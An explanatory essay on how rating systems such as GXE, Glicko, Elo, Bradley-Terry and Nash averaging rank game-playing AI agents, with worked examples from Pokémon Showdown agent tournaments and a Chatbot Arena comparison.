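WCAO stands for Win Chance vs Average Opponent. Zarel added it to Showdown's website as a possible improvement, expecting it to spread players out and make small differences easier to see. At an RD of 25, it does so in the middle of the ladder, where the step from 1500 to 1600 adds 13.0 percentage points to GXE and 14.0 to WCAO. At the top, where a finer scale would be most useful, the step from 1800 to 1900 adds 6.2 points to GXE and 6.0 to WCAO. After a reply asked about this, Zarel looked again, found little extra spread at the top and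 kept GXE. Pokémon Showdown's help page still describes GXE as the win chance against an average ladder player, which is the definition of WCAO.

### GXE as a restatement of Glicko

Once two agents have the same RD, $s$ is the same for both, and GXE depends only on the rating. At Showdown's minimum RD of 25 it is

$$\text{GXE} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1500 - R)/434}},$$

which always rises with $R$. Agents with equal RDs must therefore come out in the same order by GXE as by Glicko. This is the normal situation among frozen agents with many matches, which all end up at the minimum RD.

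Differences in RD have little effect on GXE. An agent rated 1905 with an RD of 60 and one rated 1900 with an RD of 25 both have a GXE of 89.3%. Ranking by GXE can differ from ranking by Glicko rating only when the ratings are close.

GXE is a way of interpreting Glicko ratings, so agreement between the two on a leaderboard is almost no evidence that the ratings are right. They would agree even if every Glicko rating were wrong. In *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Ratings*, Antar warns Pokémon players that people often mistake GXE for an alternative to Glicko. The PokéAgent Challenge reported Bradley-Terry, Elo, Glicko and GXE, but only three of the four could have disagreed in an informative way.

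### Ten agents

GXE comes close to the field win rate if there are many real opponents and their ratings average about 1500 with a spread of about 130 points. Fields of AI agents often meet none of these three conditions. They may contain only a dozen agents, most of them strong, and several may be checkpoints from a single training run.

Suppose ten agents have played on a human ladder and all have RDs of 25. The best is rated 1850, six near-copies from one training run are rated 1800, and the other three are rated 1700, 1600 and 1500. If these ratings are accurate, the expected-score formula gives each agent's chance against the other nine. The table also shows what GXE would be if the ten had instead played only one another on their own server. Every agent starts at 1500 there, so their ratings would average about 1500 instead of 1745, with roughly the same gaps.

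| Human-ladder rating | GXE, human ladder | GXE, own server | Field win rate, ten agents | Field win rate, one copy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 86.5% | 63.6% | 64.7% | 74.1% |
| 1800 (six copies) | 83.1% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 66.9% |
| 1700 | 74.3% | 44.1% | 42.8% | 51.4% |
| 1600 | 63.0% | 31.7% | 29.3% | 35.8% |
| 1500 | 50.0% | 21.4% | 18.0% | 21.7% |

The agent rated 1700 has a GXE of 74% against humans but would lose more than half of its matches against the other agents in this field. The figures are consistent because the opponents are different. Win rates within the field must average exactly 50%, since one agent's win is another's loss, while the ten agents' GXEs on the human ladder average 77%.

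On their own server, GXE is within four points of the field win rate, so it is a fair approximation there. It is less accurate in a smaller field. If five of the six copies leave, the best agent would have a rating of about 1660 and a GXE of 70.0% on the new server, compared with a field win rate of 74.1%. Most of the shortfall arises because the imaginary opponent represents a field that includes the best agent itself, while its four real opponents average 1460.

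A weakness of the field win rate is that it depends on which agents are entered, as the last column shows. Dropping the five copies raises the best agent's rate from 64.7% to 74.1%, although no agent has become stronger or weaker. A team could lower a rival's field win rate by entering more copies of an agent that the rival struggles against. The Bradley-Terry ranking would stay the same, but the published percentages would change, so a field win rate is only meaningful alongside a list of the agents in the field.

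*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) avoids the list by using one imaginary opponent, as WCAO does, but with Bradley-Terry strengths instead of Glicko ratings. It compares forecasting systems, and each match is a question that both systems answer. Its main score is a system's predicted chance of beating a neutral opponent of strength zero, where the strengths of all the systems add up to zero. For the ten agents above, the same calculation comes within two percentage points of the field win rate. The score still depends on the field, because adding a copy of a system shifts the average strength and therefore the neutral opponent.

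### The 2025 critique

In 2025 a Smogon member published *Understanding Glicko Ratings*, which argues that GXE is "ultimately harmful in any serious use". The main complaint is that GXE combines a rating and its uncertainty into one number, when Glicko deliberately keeps them separate. A longer version of the argument, in the discussion of *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Ratings*, gives the example of a player rated 1800 with an RD of 50. The critic puts the player's chance of beating a 1500±130 opponent anywhere between 55% and 95%, and says that printing only a best estimate of 85% hides that range.

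The critic also discussed Smogon's use of GXE to decide who can vote in its "suspect tests", which consider restricting a Pokémon. According to the critic, some players repeatedly open new accounts in the hope of a lucky streak, while some excellent players take a long time to qualify because of bad luck. The critic proposed replacing the GXE requirement with two thresholds, such as a rating of at least 1800 and an RD of at most 50.

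The reply corrected the critic's claim that most active players have RDs above 100 and would get a GXE of zero under X-Act's rule. Showdown caps the RD at 130, and a player's RD falls to 100 after about five games. The reply also noted that Showdown orders its ladder and pairs players by Elo, not GXE. It then argued that the formula is Glickman's own, applied to a standard opponent, that any ranking has to reduce two numbers to one, and that the critic's thresholds came from the same kind of guesswork as Smogon's GXE targets.

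The critic is right that a best estimate without its range is incomplete, but the range of 55% to 95% is too wide. Most of it comes from the opponent's RD of 130, which represents the variety of opponents on the ladder, and GXE is meant to average over that variety. Only the player's own RD of 50 measures uncertainty about the player. Moving the player's rating down and up by two RDs gives win chances of about 74% and 89%, around a GXE of 83%. A leaderboard can answer the objection by printing that interval next to the GXE.

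The reply's most important concession is that GXE does not accurately estimate a player's average chance against a random opponent and is meant only to rank players. X-Act had claimed that the estimate was very near the true percentage. If the reply is right, the argument that GXE is easy to read is weaker, because readers will take 83% to mean 83 wins in 100. And if only the order matters, agents with equal RDs could just as well be sorted by Glicko rating.

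### GXE on human and local ladders

*PokaiTrainer* shows how far the different figures can diverge for one agent. Its two runs on the public ladder, with different search settings, produced these results:

| Run | Games won | Sets won | GXE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 53.1% | 58.7% | 73.7% |
| Larger search | 56.0% | 60.0% | 71.9% |

The sets were best of three, which favours the better player, so the percentage is higher than it would be for single games. The run with more wins has the lower GXE because its opponents or the order of its results were less favourable. Neither the difference in wins nor the difference in GXE means much. If each set counts as one rated match, the RD after 75 sets is about 39 points, or about 4 percentage points of GXE. The paper reports the agent's strength as a GXE of 72 to 74, which is sensible because the ladder picked the opponents.

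The Metamon project, which trains Pokémon agents on records of human battles, has used GXE from the start. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports results from ranked battles between its agents and people in the first four generations of the game. The largest agent trained only on human battles had GXEs between 41% and 58%, and later agents that also trained on self-play reached 64% to 80%. The best human players had GXEs of 74% to 90%. These figures all come from Showdown's ladders, so agents and humans can reasonably be compared within one format.

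An agent's rating depends on the ratings of the accounts it plays. The best agent, SynRL-V2, reached a rating of 1761±35 in the first generation, a GXE of 79.9%, but its rating fell over its next 100 games. A tournament had required top players to open new accounts, so the agent faced strong opponents with low ratings and lost more points for its defeats than it should have.

The project's later software page, UT-Austin-RPL's *Metamon*, lists GXEs for the same agents on the human ladder and on a local ladder where they play only each other. It warns that the local values have "no connection to ratings on the public ladder".

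| Agent and format | GXE, human ladder | GXE, local ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Kakuna, generation 1 | 82% | 75% |
| SyntheticRLV2, generation 1 | 77% | 50% |
| Kakuna, generation 9 | 71% | 76% |

The local ladder is an easier field for Kakuna in generation 9, where it includes older agents that never trained for the format, and a harder one in generation 1. A harder field alone would lower both agents' ratings by about the same amount, but the gap between them also changes. Converting back with the 434-point formula puts Kakuna roughly 60 points ahead of SyntheticRLV2 among humans and roughly 205 ahead locally. The human figures may come from different periods and the ratings are quite noisy, but it would take a lot of noise to explain a difference of that size. Kakuna trained on millions of battles between agents of this family, which may have taught it more about beating them than about beating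 people.

Karten and colleagues report GXEs for their baseline agents in separate charts for trained agents and language models, and state that each value is relative only to the agents in its own chart. A language model and a trained agent that both have a GXE of 80% are therefore not necessarily equally strong.

### Fixed opponents

Testing against a fixed opponent avoids the problem of a changing field. If an agent wins 60% against a frozen program this year and its successor wins 75% next year, both figures come from the same test. Ananda Kumar reports such results with a Wilson interval, a type of confidence interval that still works for percentages near 0% and 100%, and adds the rating gap from the inverse Elo formula "as a convenience only".

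The caution is justified, because converting a single pairing's win rate into a rating lead adds no information. An agent that wins 90 of 100 matches has a Wilson interval of 82.6% to 94.5%. Its implied lead is 382 points, with an interval from 270 to 493. With 100 wins out of 100, the win rate's interval is 96.3% to 100%, so the lead's interval starts at 566 points and has no upper limit. The conversion also assumes that success against this opponent carries over to others. In the round robin of A, B and C, A's lead over C was 10 points smaller when estimated from their matches alone than when fitted to all the matches.

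Agents in training can break that assumption badly. *PokaiTrainer* found that the win rate against one older agent kept inflating as later versions learned to exploit that agent, so it instead judged progress against the version from the twentieth training round. Grigsby and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on 2 million extra battles against recent versions of itself. It became significantly better at beating them but improved only inconsistently against humans. To select agents for the human ladder, they also used the average win rate against six simple hand-written programs, but their best agents eventually saturated it.

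McPheeters combines a fixed set of opponents with a Bradley-Terry fit in the StarCraft tournament. He rates all the programs from all the games at once, then averages the ratings of the five programs that each language model wrote. The expected-score formula turns this average rating $R$ into a chance against each of twelve reference programs, nine competitive human-written ones and three demonstration programs. Their mean, $G(R)$, is a field win rate over a field that language models cannot fill with copies of their own work. A final step stretches the scale so that Four Gate Dragoon, the weakest demonstration program, scores 0 and Stardust, the strongest human-written one, scores 100:

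$$\text{Bench}(R) = 100 \cdot \frac{G(R) - G(R_{\text{weakest}})}{G(R_{\text{strongest}}) - G(R_{\text{weakest}})}.$$

After this step the score is no longer a win rate. If the weakest program's average chance of winning against the reference programs were 10% and the strongest's 85%, a score of 50 would correspond to winning 47.5% of those matches, and a score of 100 to winning 85%.

Averaging ratings before converting them to win rates also overstates the performance of models whose programs vary in quality. Suppose a model writes two programs, rated 1000 and 2000, and the reference program is rated 1300. The average rating of 1500 predicts a 76% win rate, but the two programs would win 15% and 98% of their matches, an average of 57%. Converting each rating first and then averaging the percentages gives a better estimate of how the model's next program is likely to do.

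## The case against any single rating

A round robin of fifty agents produces 1,225 head-to-head win rates, which Bradley-Terry, Elo and Glicko each reduce to 49 rating differences. Some critics hold that the table of win rates is the real result of a tournament and that every rating is a lossy summary of it. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that many different tables lead to identical ratings, so nobody can recover the table from the ratings.

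### Cycles

In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the third. All three get the same rating, so the expected-score formula predicts 50% for matches whose result is certain. Changing the ratings doesn't help, because any order of the three puts at least one option below one that it beats.

Balduzzi and colleagues describe a cycle among the Go program Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a network that judges positions and the other a network that proposes moves. The position-judging version beat the move-proposing version in 70% of games, the move-proposing version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the position-judging version in 60% of games. Elo ratings for these three programs and five other AlphaGo versions gave the move-proposing version a 59% chance of beating the position-judging one, although it had won only 30% of their games.

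Cycles also appeared in the fifty-agent round robin of Exploding Kittens. Ananda Kumar found that 15% of all possible trios among the top twenty agents form a cycle. If every pairing were a coin flip, 25% would. Some of these cycles must be luck, since each win rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points after 500 games per pairing. But the lower-rated agent won 26 of the 190 pairings by more than luck would plausibly explain, and chance alone should produce at most about five such results.

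### Odds that don't add up

Rating gaps add, so the log-odds must add too. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that ratings can reproduce a whole table exactly only if the log-odds around every trio sum to zero. In the round robin of A, B and C, where the pairings imply leads of 70, 147 and 191 points, the sum misses zero by about 27 points. Dividing that error equally, with 9 points to each pairing, gives gaps of 61, 138 and 200, close to the Bradley-Terry fit. Any table can be split this way into a part that ratings can express and a cyclic remainder.

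That remainder can put the wrong agent on top even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three players. Player 1 beats each of the others with probability $\gamma$, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$. In each round robin, player 1 wins an average of $2\gamma$ games and player 2 wins an average of $1 - \gamma + \delta$. Player 2 therefore gets the higher rating whenever $\delta > 3\gamma - 1$, for example when $\gamma$ is 0.55 and $\delta$ is 0.9.

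In the altered version of the A, B and C table, B beat both of the others 55–45, and A beat C 90–10. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, the term in voting theory for a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. Bradley-Terry ranks B second, however, because A won more matches in total.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

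$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)\big).$$

The stronger player is always the favourite, and consistency determines by how much. Strengths of 4.4 for B, 0 for A and −4.4 for C, with consistencies of 0.046, 1 and 0.5 respectively, reproduce the table exactly. B ranks first, and its low consistency explains its narrow wins. The exact fit does not test the model, though, because six parameters can easily fit three win rates.

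Bertrand and colleagues tested the models by hiding 20% of the entries in win tables from many games and predicting them from the rest. The two-number model was more accurate than Elo, especially on games full of cycles. On tables of pure noise, extra parameters made the predictions worse. They also concede that their scores are harder to interpret than Elo's, particularly when the game has cycles, because strength then no longer ranks the players.

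### Copies of one agent

A rating also depends on who else is in the field. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B in 55% of matches, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. A Bradley-Terry fit to a round robin puts A 221 points above C, which predicts a 78% win rate. If the field contains ten copies of B, the gap shrinks to 88 points and the prediction falls to 62%, although neither A nor C has changed. The gap shrinks because A and C each play ten times as many matches against copies of B as against each other, and their win rates against B are close, at 55% and 48%.

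Adding copies of an agent can even create a leader where there was none. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of their matches, so that all three have equal ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues add a second copy of C, which loses to B and beats A. A Bradley-Terry fit to the new round robin then puts B 179 points above A. Extra copies leave the Bradley-Terry order unchanged only if one strength per agent describes the results. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* proves that when it doesn't, the ratings also depend on how often each pair plays.

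Near-copies are common in agent tournaments because developers enter several saved versions from one training run. Ananda Kumar's fifty agents were the best ten versions from each of five training recipes. Nine of the twenty that reached his playoff came from a single recipe. An organiser could remove near-copies by hand, but would first have to decide how similar two agents can be before one is removed.

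### Games won or opponents beaten

Even without fitting a model, an organiser can count wins by games or by opponents beaten, and the two counts can rank agents differently. Ananda Kumar compares one agent that wins two pairings 70–30 and loses two 45–55 with another that wins three pairings 52–48 and loses one 48–52. The first has won 57.5% of its games but beaten only two of its four opponents, while the second has won 51% of its games and beaten three. In a round robin, Bradley-Terry ranks by games won, so it ranks the first agent higher, whereas counting opponents beaten ranks the second higher.

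The two orders did differ in his playoff, where each pair of the twenty agents played 2,000 games. The same agent came first in both, beating all nineteen opponents and winning 54.5% of its games. The agent that came second by Bradley-Terry won 53.9% of its games but beat only eight opponents and lost to eleven, which put it ninth by opponents beaten. It won an average of 64.6% of its games against the opponents it beat and 46.1% against those it lost to.

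In the earlier stage with fifty agents, the same agent ranked first by Bradley-Terry and eighth by number of opponents beaten. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The eventual playoff winner's win rates ranged only from 49% to 70%, and it lost two of its 49 pairings. Every agent lost at least one pairing, so that stage had no Condorcet winner. Ananda Kumar concludes that there is no single correct ranking and recommends publishing a rating, a record of opponents beaten and results against outside opponents.

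Counting opponents beaten also has a drawback, because a 50.1% result counts as much as a 70% one. An agent with a 51% chance of winning each game against an opponent will still lose a 500-game pairing about a third of the time, and a 2,000-game pairing nearly a fifth of the time. Much of the ranking among closely matched agents is therefore noise.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Another way to rank the agents is the Kemeny-Young method from voting theory, which picks the order that the fewest results contradict. In the altered table, the order B, A, C contradicts 100 of the 300 results: A's 45 wins over B, C's 45 wins over B and C's 10 wins over A. The next best order, A, B, C, contradicts 110, so B, the Condorcet winner, comes first. The method always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one.

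The difficulty is the number of possible orders. Sixteen agents have about 21 trillion. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, replace the search with a smooth problem. Each agent gets a rating $\theta$ between fixed limits, such as 0 and 100. If $N_{ab}$ is the number of times $a$ beat $b$, the ratings should minimise

$$L = \sum_{a,b} N_{ab}\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{(\theta_a - \theta_b)/\tau}}.$$

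Each win adds nearly 0 to the total if the winner's rating is far above the loser's, and nearly 1 if it is far below. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharp the transition between these values is. A program starts all agents at the same rating, then repeatedly takes a small batch of results and moves the ratings slightly in the direction that lowers $L$. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to combine the rankings of sixteen candidate algorithms across as many as 360 games.

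Bradley-Terry penalizes upsets more heavily than Soft Condorcet Optimization does. If $q$ is the probability of the actual result under the ratings, Bradley-Terry adds $-\ln q$ to its loss, which grows without limit as the upset becomes less likely. Soft Condorcet Optimization adds $1 - q$, which never exceeds 1.

This loss also favours a Condorcet winner $c$. The matches between $c$ and any opponent $b$ contribute a constant plus $(N_{cb} - N_{bc})\,\sigma((\theta_b - \theta_c)/\tau)$. The first factor is positive because $c$ beat $b$ more often than it lost, so raising $\theta_c$ always lowers the loss. The best solution therefore gives $c$ the maximum rating. But it does so whether $c$ wins 51% or 99% of its matches, so the ratings don't show the size of its lead. The guarantee also applies only to the global minimum of $L$, and gradient descent can settle in one of its other local minima.

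Lanctot and colleagues tested how often that happens on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of data from elections, sports and other sources. With up to 500 candidates, the method ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of the sets that had one, depending on the number of candidates. With more than 500, it did so in 56%. On the 865 sets small enough for an exact Kemeny-Young solution, the method's order disagreed with the Kemeny-Young order on at most 4.3% of pairs on average.

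They then simulated twenty agents playing four-player contests. When at least 59% of the pairs had never met, Soft Condorcet Optimization ranked the agents closest to their true order. Elo, which they fitted to all results at once, did about as well when opponents met at random but worse when agents faced others of similar skill.

The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, among 52,958 people. Lanctot and colleagues fitted ratings to about 28,000 games, then counted how many of the 21 pairs of players in each remaining game finished in the opposite order from the one their ratings predicted. Elo misordered an average of 8.34 pairs per game, Soft Condorcet Optimization 8.10, and a variant with a different loss 8.05.

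That improvement is small, from 39.7% of pairs wrong to 38.3% at best. It is also slightly overstated, because the figures come from the point in fitting where error on the test games was lowest, and the error rose afterwards. The improvement does not show that Condorcet winners matter for prediction, because the best variant is not guaranteed to rank them first.

Soft Condorcet Optimization still gives each agent a single rating, so it can't represent a cycle any better than Bradley-Terry can. It also doesn't solve the problem of copies, because the Kemeny-Young method it approximates doesn't solve it either.

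### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that adding copies of an agent would not change the ratings. It converts each win rate into log-odds, then sets up a game in which two players each choose a team, meaning a set of weights over the agents. A team's payoff is its weighted average log-odds against the other team. The method finds a team that no other team beats on average, known as a Nash equilibrium, and picks the most evenly weighted one if there are several. Each agent's score is its weighted average log-odds against that team.

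In a balanced cycle of A, B and C, each agent has weight 1/3 and scores zero. Adding a second copy of C splits C's weight into 1/6 for each copy and leaves A and B at 1/3 each. Every agent still scores zero, so B no longer gains from the extra copy.

If one agent is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other agent head-to-head, Nash averaging gives it all the weight, and every other agent's score depends only on its matches against the winner. In Ananda Kumar's playoff, Nash averaging would use 19 of the 190 pairings and leave out the 342,000 games in the other 171.

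Nash averaging scores can also jump when a win rate changes slightly. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B about 82% of the time, B beats C about 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If A wins 49.75% of its matches against C, the three form a cycle and all tie at zero. If A wins 50.25%, A gets all the weight and B falls 261 points behind. Measuring the win rate to within that half percentage point takes about 10,000 matches between A and C alone. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge the jumps and call Nash "a harsh master" because it evaluates agents against the most difficult opposition.

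In their 2023 paper, Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, a related voting method that uses the margins of victory between candidates in place of log-odds and is also immune to copies. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of this older method for more general payoffs. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues repeatedly find the winning group, remove it and solve again for the rest. Agents in a cycle at the top share first place.

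### Multidimensional Elo

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed keeping the Elo rating and adding a few numbers that describe an agent's style. In the simplest version, agent $i$ has a rating $r_i$ and a pair of coordinates $(x_i, y_i)$, and its log-odds against $j$ are

$$r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j.$$

The last two terms can represent a cycle. If three agents have equal ratings and sit at equal distances around a circle centred on zero, each has the advantage over the next. For the three Go programs, this version gave win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%, compared with actual rates of 70%, 100% and 60%. The close fit is weak evidence because the method used 24 numbers to describe the 28 win rates among eight programs.

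The method has done less well on larger sets of real results. Tang and colleagues tested it under the name Elo2k, and it predicted less well than ordinary Elo on five of their eight data sets. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) attributes much of this record to faults in the original update rule.

The first fault is a feedback loop. After each match, an agent's coordinates change in proportion to the size of its opponent's coordinates. Suppose two agents start at $(x, 0)$ and $(0, x)$, where $x$ is small, and the step size is 0.9. Each win for the first agent multiplies $x$ by about 1.45, and each loss multiplies it by about 0.55. If the first agent wins 60% of its matches, the losses outweigh the wins, so $x$ shrinks towards zero and the predicted win rate drifts to 50%. If the step size is too large, the coordinates can instead grow without limit. Dividing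 each change by the combined length of the two agents' coordinates fixes this by keeping the steps within bounds.

The second fault is that agents can't all start with the same coordinates, as they can start with the same rating in ordinary Elo. If they do, the system can never use more than two dimensions, however many it has, so the guide recommends random starting values. Even then, many different sets of coordinates predict the same win rates, so two runs on the same matches can give an agent different coordinates, and only the predictions are meaningful.

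The guide shows the feedback loop in a simulation of two players. Its explanation for the poor results on real data is plausible but still a hypothesis. The fix also doesn't give the organiser a ranking, and copies can still distort the ratings.

### Why leaderboards still use one number

Organisers often have to choose which agents advance. The PokéAgent Challenge had eight qualifying places in its tournament, and filling them from a table of win rates means putting the agents in order, whether with a published formula or by judgement. Any such order will be wrong about some pairings. In the top twenty of Ananda Kumar's fifty-agent stage, the Bradley-Terry order was clearly wrong about 26 of the 190 pairings, or 14%. Those errors matter, but the order is still useful.

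Defenders of ratings also argue that cycles matter less among the best players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that many games have the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards the best and worst play. The paper proves that Go contains cycles of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, but these are weak strategies that people would be unlikely to play. It also reports finding the predicted shape in nine games.

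*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same pattern in human games from two online chess sites. *JiangJun* (2023) reports it in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycles among strategies that won 40% to 60% of their games on average. Bertrand and colleagues' model showed no cycles when they looked only at pairs of strong chess players who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft looked less orderly, even among pairs with over 200 games.

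The spinning-top pattern helps a leaderboard only if its leaders are near the tip, where play is close to the best possible and cycles are rare. The best agents in a tournament may still be far from that level, and in Exploding Kittens the top twenty were full of cycles. An organiser has to check each game's results table for them.

A final defense of single ratings is that the table of pairwise results is itself uncertain. It records exactly what happened, but each cell is only an estimate of how the pair's next match will go. In the fifty-agent round robin, the standard error on a pair's win rate is 2.2 percentage points in the table and about half a point in the Bradley-Terry prediction, which draws on all 24,500 games that each agent played. The prediction can still be wrong by more than that if one strength per agent can't explain the pair's results. With few matches per pair, chance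 usually causes a larger error in the table than the model causes in the prediction, and on a ladder many cells are empty.

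## What four methods said about the same matches

Karten and colleagues calculated four ratings for each agent in the PokéAgent Challenge from the same battles, and used two of those ratings to fill the tournament places. Anyone can check the ratings against the new matches played in the tournament.

### The qualifier

The qualifier ran for a week in each of two formats, Gen 1 OU and Gen 9 OU, which use the rules of the first and ninth generations of the Pokémon games. The PokéAgent Challenge website had announced that the top eight teams by Elo in each format would advance, as long as their Glicko RD was 40 or less. An agent that starts at an RD of 130 reaches 40 after about 70 even matches. Karten and colleagues report a different rule, which gave two places to the leaders by Elo and six to the leaders by FH-BT who had played at least 250 battles.

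Elo may also have influenced the FH-BT and Glicko ratings by affecting which agents played each other. According to PokéAgent Challenge's *An Intro to Pokémon AI for Researchers*, Showdown tends to match people with similar Elo ratings, and the competition server may have done the same.

After 35,000 battles, Karten and colleagues found strong agreement among all their metrics. In Gen 9, the search program FoulPlay ranked above the organisers' baselines, including strong private ones, on every metric. Three other entrants, Q, PA-Agent and piploop, ranked between the best public baseline and the private ones. In Gen 1, PA-Agent led the entrants by a wide margin, but the organisers' private agent Kadabra3 ranked first overall. Baselines could not enter the tournament, so PA-Agent became the first seed.

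The organisers' chart of the final standings plots each agent's FH-BT rating against its disagreement with GXE, which they measure from a straight trend line. Some of that disagreement is an artefact, because GXE is an S-shaped function of the Glicko rating. Suppose every agent had identical FH-BT and Glicko ratings, and the trend line ran from an agent rated 1500, with a GXE of 50%, to one rated 1900, with a GXE of 89%. An agent rated 1700 would have a GXE of 74%, for which the line gives a rating of about 1747, so the chart would show a disagreement of about 47 points.

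### The brackets

The eight qualifiers in each format played a knockout tournament where the first team to win 50 battles won the match. The first seed won both tournaments. PA-Agent beat 4thLesson 50–28 in the Gen 1 final, and FoulPlay beat Q 50–14 in the Gen 9 final.

A match of up to 99 battles heavily favours the better agent. An agent that wins 55% of single battles, a lead of 35 points, wins such a match about 84% of the time, and one that wins 60% of single battles wins it about 98% of the time. The finals imply leads of roughly 100 and 220 points. If all eight teams in each bracket had been equally strong, the chance of both first seeds winning would have been 1 in 64, so the qualifying ratings clearly contained information about strength.

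The brackets can't distinguish the four rating methods, because all four would have picked the same favourites. FoulPlay led by every metric, and PA-Agent's margin was wide. To compare the methods, the organisers would have needed long matches between agents that Elo and FH-BT ranked in opposite orders.

The qualifying table also doesn't explain one Gen 9 bracket result well. Q and PA-Agent had finished in the same chasing group, but FoulPlay narrowly beat PA-Agent in the semi-final and then beat Q by a wide margin in the final. PA-Agent may have been stronger than Q, or its style may have troubled FoulPlay.

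### 1.6 million matches

Karten and colleagues also applied Bradley-Terry, Elo, Glicko-1 and GXE to a much larger record of more than 1.6 million agent matches. Entrants played only about 110,000 battles in the practice and qualifying stages combined, so most of these matches were presumably between the organisers' own agents, which include thirty trained versions from the Metamon project.

The top three agents were the same under all four methods. From fourth place down, the methods disagreed systematically, and Elo "diverged from Bradley–Terry even when error bars did not overlap". Elo has no error bars of its own, so this most likely means that Elo reversed the order of some pairs of agents whose Bradley-Terry error bars did not overlap. Glicko-1 stayed close to Bradley-Terry.

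Readers can see which methods agree from a chart of rank correlations, which appears next to the rating histories of a few selected agents. The text gives no numbers for these comparisons, so readers cannot tell from it how closely Elo's ranking matched Bradley-Terry's or how many agents changed rank.

These results are compatible with the strong alignment in the qualifier, because two rankings can have a high rank correlation and still differ by many small swaps in the middle. The larger record probably also contained more agents of nearly equal strength, since its thirty versions came from one training project.

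The paper gives mixed answers on which rating is best. The main text uses FH-BT as the primary metric, and the qualifier section calls it more accurate and cites the appendix for support. But the appendix says Glicko-1 "offered the best tradeoff" and criticises leaderboards that use Bradley-Terry without reporting uncertainty.

Much of this tension is only apparent. FH-BT comes with bootstrap error bars, so the criticism does not apply to it. The praise for Glicko concerns live leaderboards, which need a new rating after every match, and compares it with raw Elo, not FH-BT. The claim about accuracy is still unsupported, though, because the appendix measures how closely the other methods agree with Bradley-Terry, and that can't show that Bradley-Terry itself is accurate.

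### The opposite result on Chatbot Arena

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on language models and found nearly the reverse. They used two sets of human votes, treating each vote as a match. The larger set, from Chatbot Arena, had 57 models and 244,978 match-ups, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The smaller set came from SLAM, a tool reviewers use to compare models on questions from a particular field. It had 11 models and 2,858 match-ups, spread almost evenly, with 501 to 529 per model.

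The comparison covers Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method, in which imaginary walkers move from model to model. Each walker picks a random match involving its current model and goes to the winner with a probability of 0.8. The method ranks models by how many walkers they attract. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

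| Rankings compared | Chatbot Arena | SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Elo and Bradley-Terry | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Glicko and Bradley-Terry | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Elo and Glicko | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Bradley-Terry and raw win rate | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Glicko and raw win rate | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Elo and raw win rate | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The meaning of these correlations depends on how many models are ranked. Among 57 models, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings typically put a model about six places apart, and 0.81 means about ten places. Among 11 models, 0.99 means that the rankings differ only by one swap of neighbours. So on SLAM, Glicko and Bradley-Terry ordered only one pair of models differently, while on Arena their rankings differed throughout the table.

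Daynauth and colleagues judged the methods in two ways. To test transitivity, they listed the trios in which one model beat a second in most of their match-ups and the second beat a third, then counted how many of these orders each ranking kept. To test prediction, they fitted each method to 75% of the matches and predicted how many of the remaining 25% each model would win. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which compares predicted with actual wins and equals 1 if the two numbers match.

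| Method | Trios kept, Arena | Trios kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The transitivity scores look very low partly because one reversed pair makes a whole trio fail. If reversals were spread evenly over the table, Bradley-Terry's 77.3% would mean that about 8% of pairs were in the wrong order, and Glicko's 56.5% about 17%. The test also counts a 51% majority the same as a 90% one. On SLAM, the methods differ very little. The percentages are consistent with a total of 120 trios, of which Bradley-Terry kept 68 in order and the Markov chain 62.

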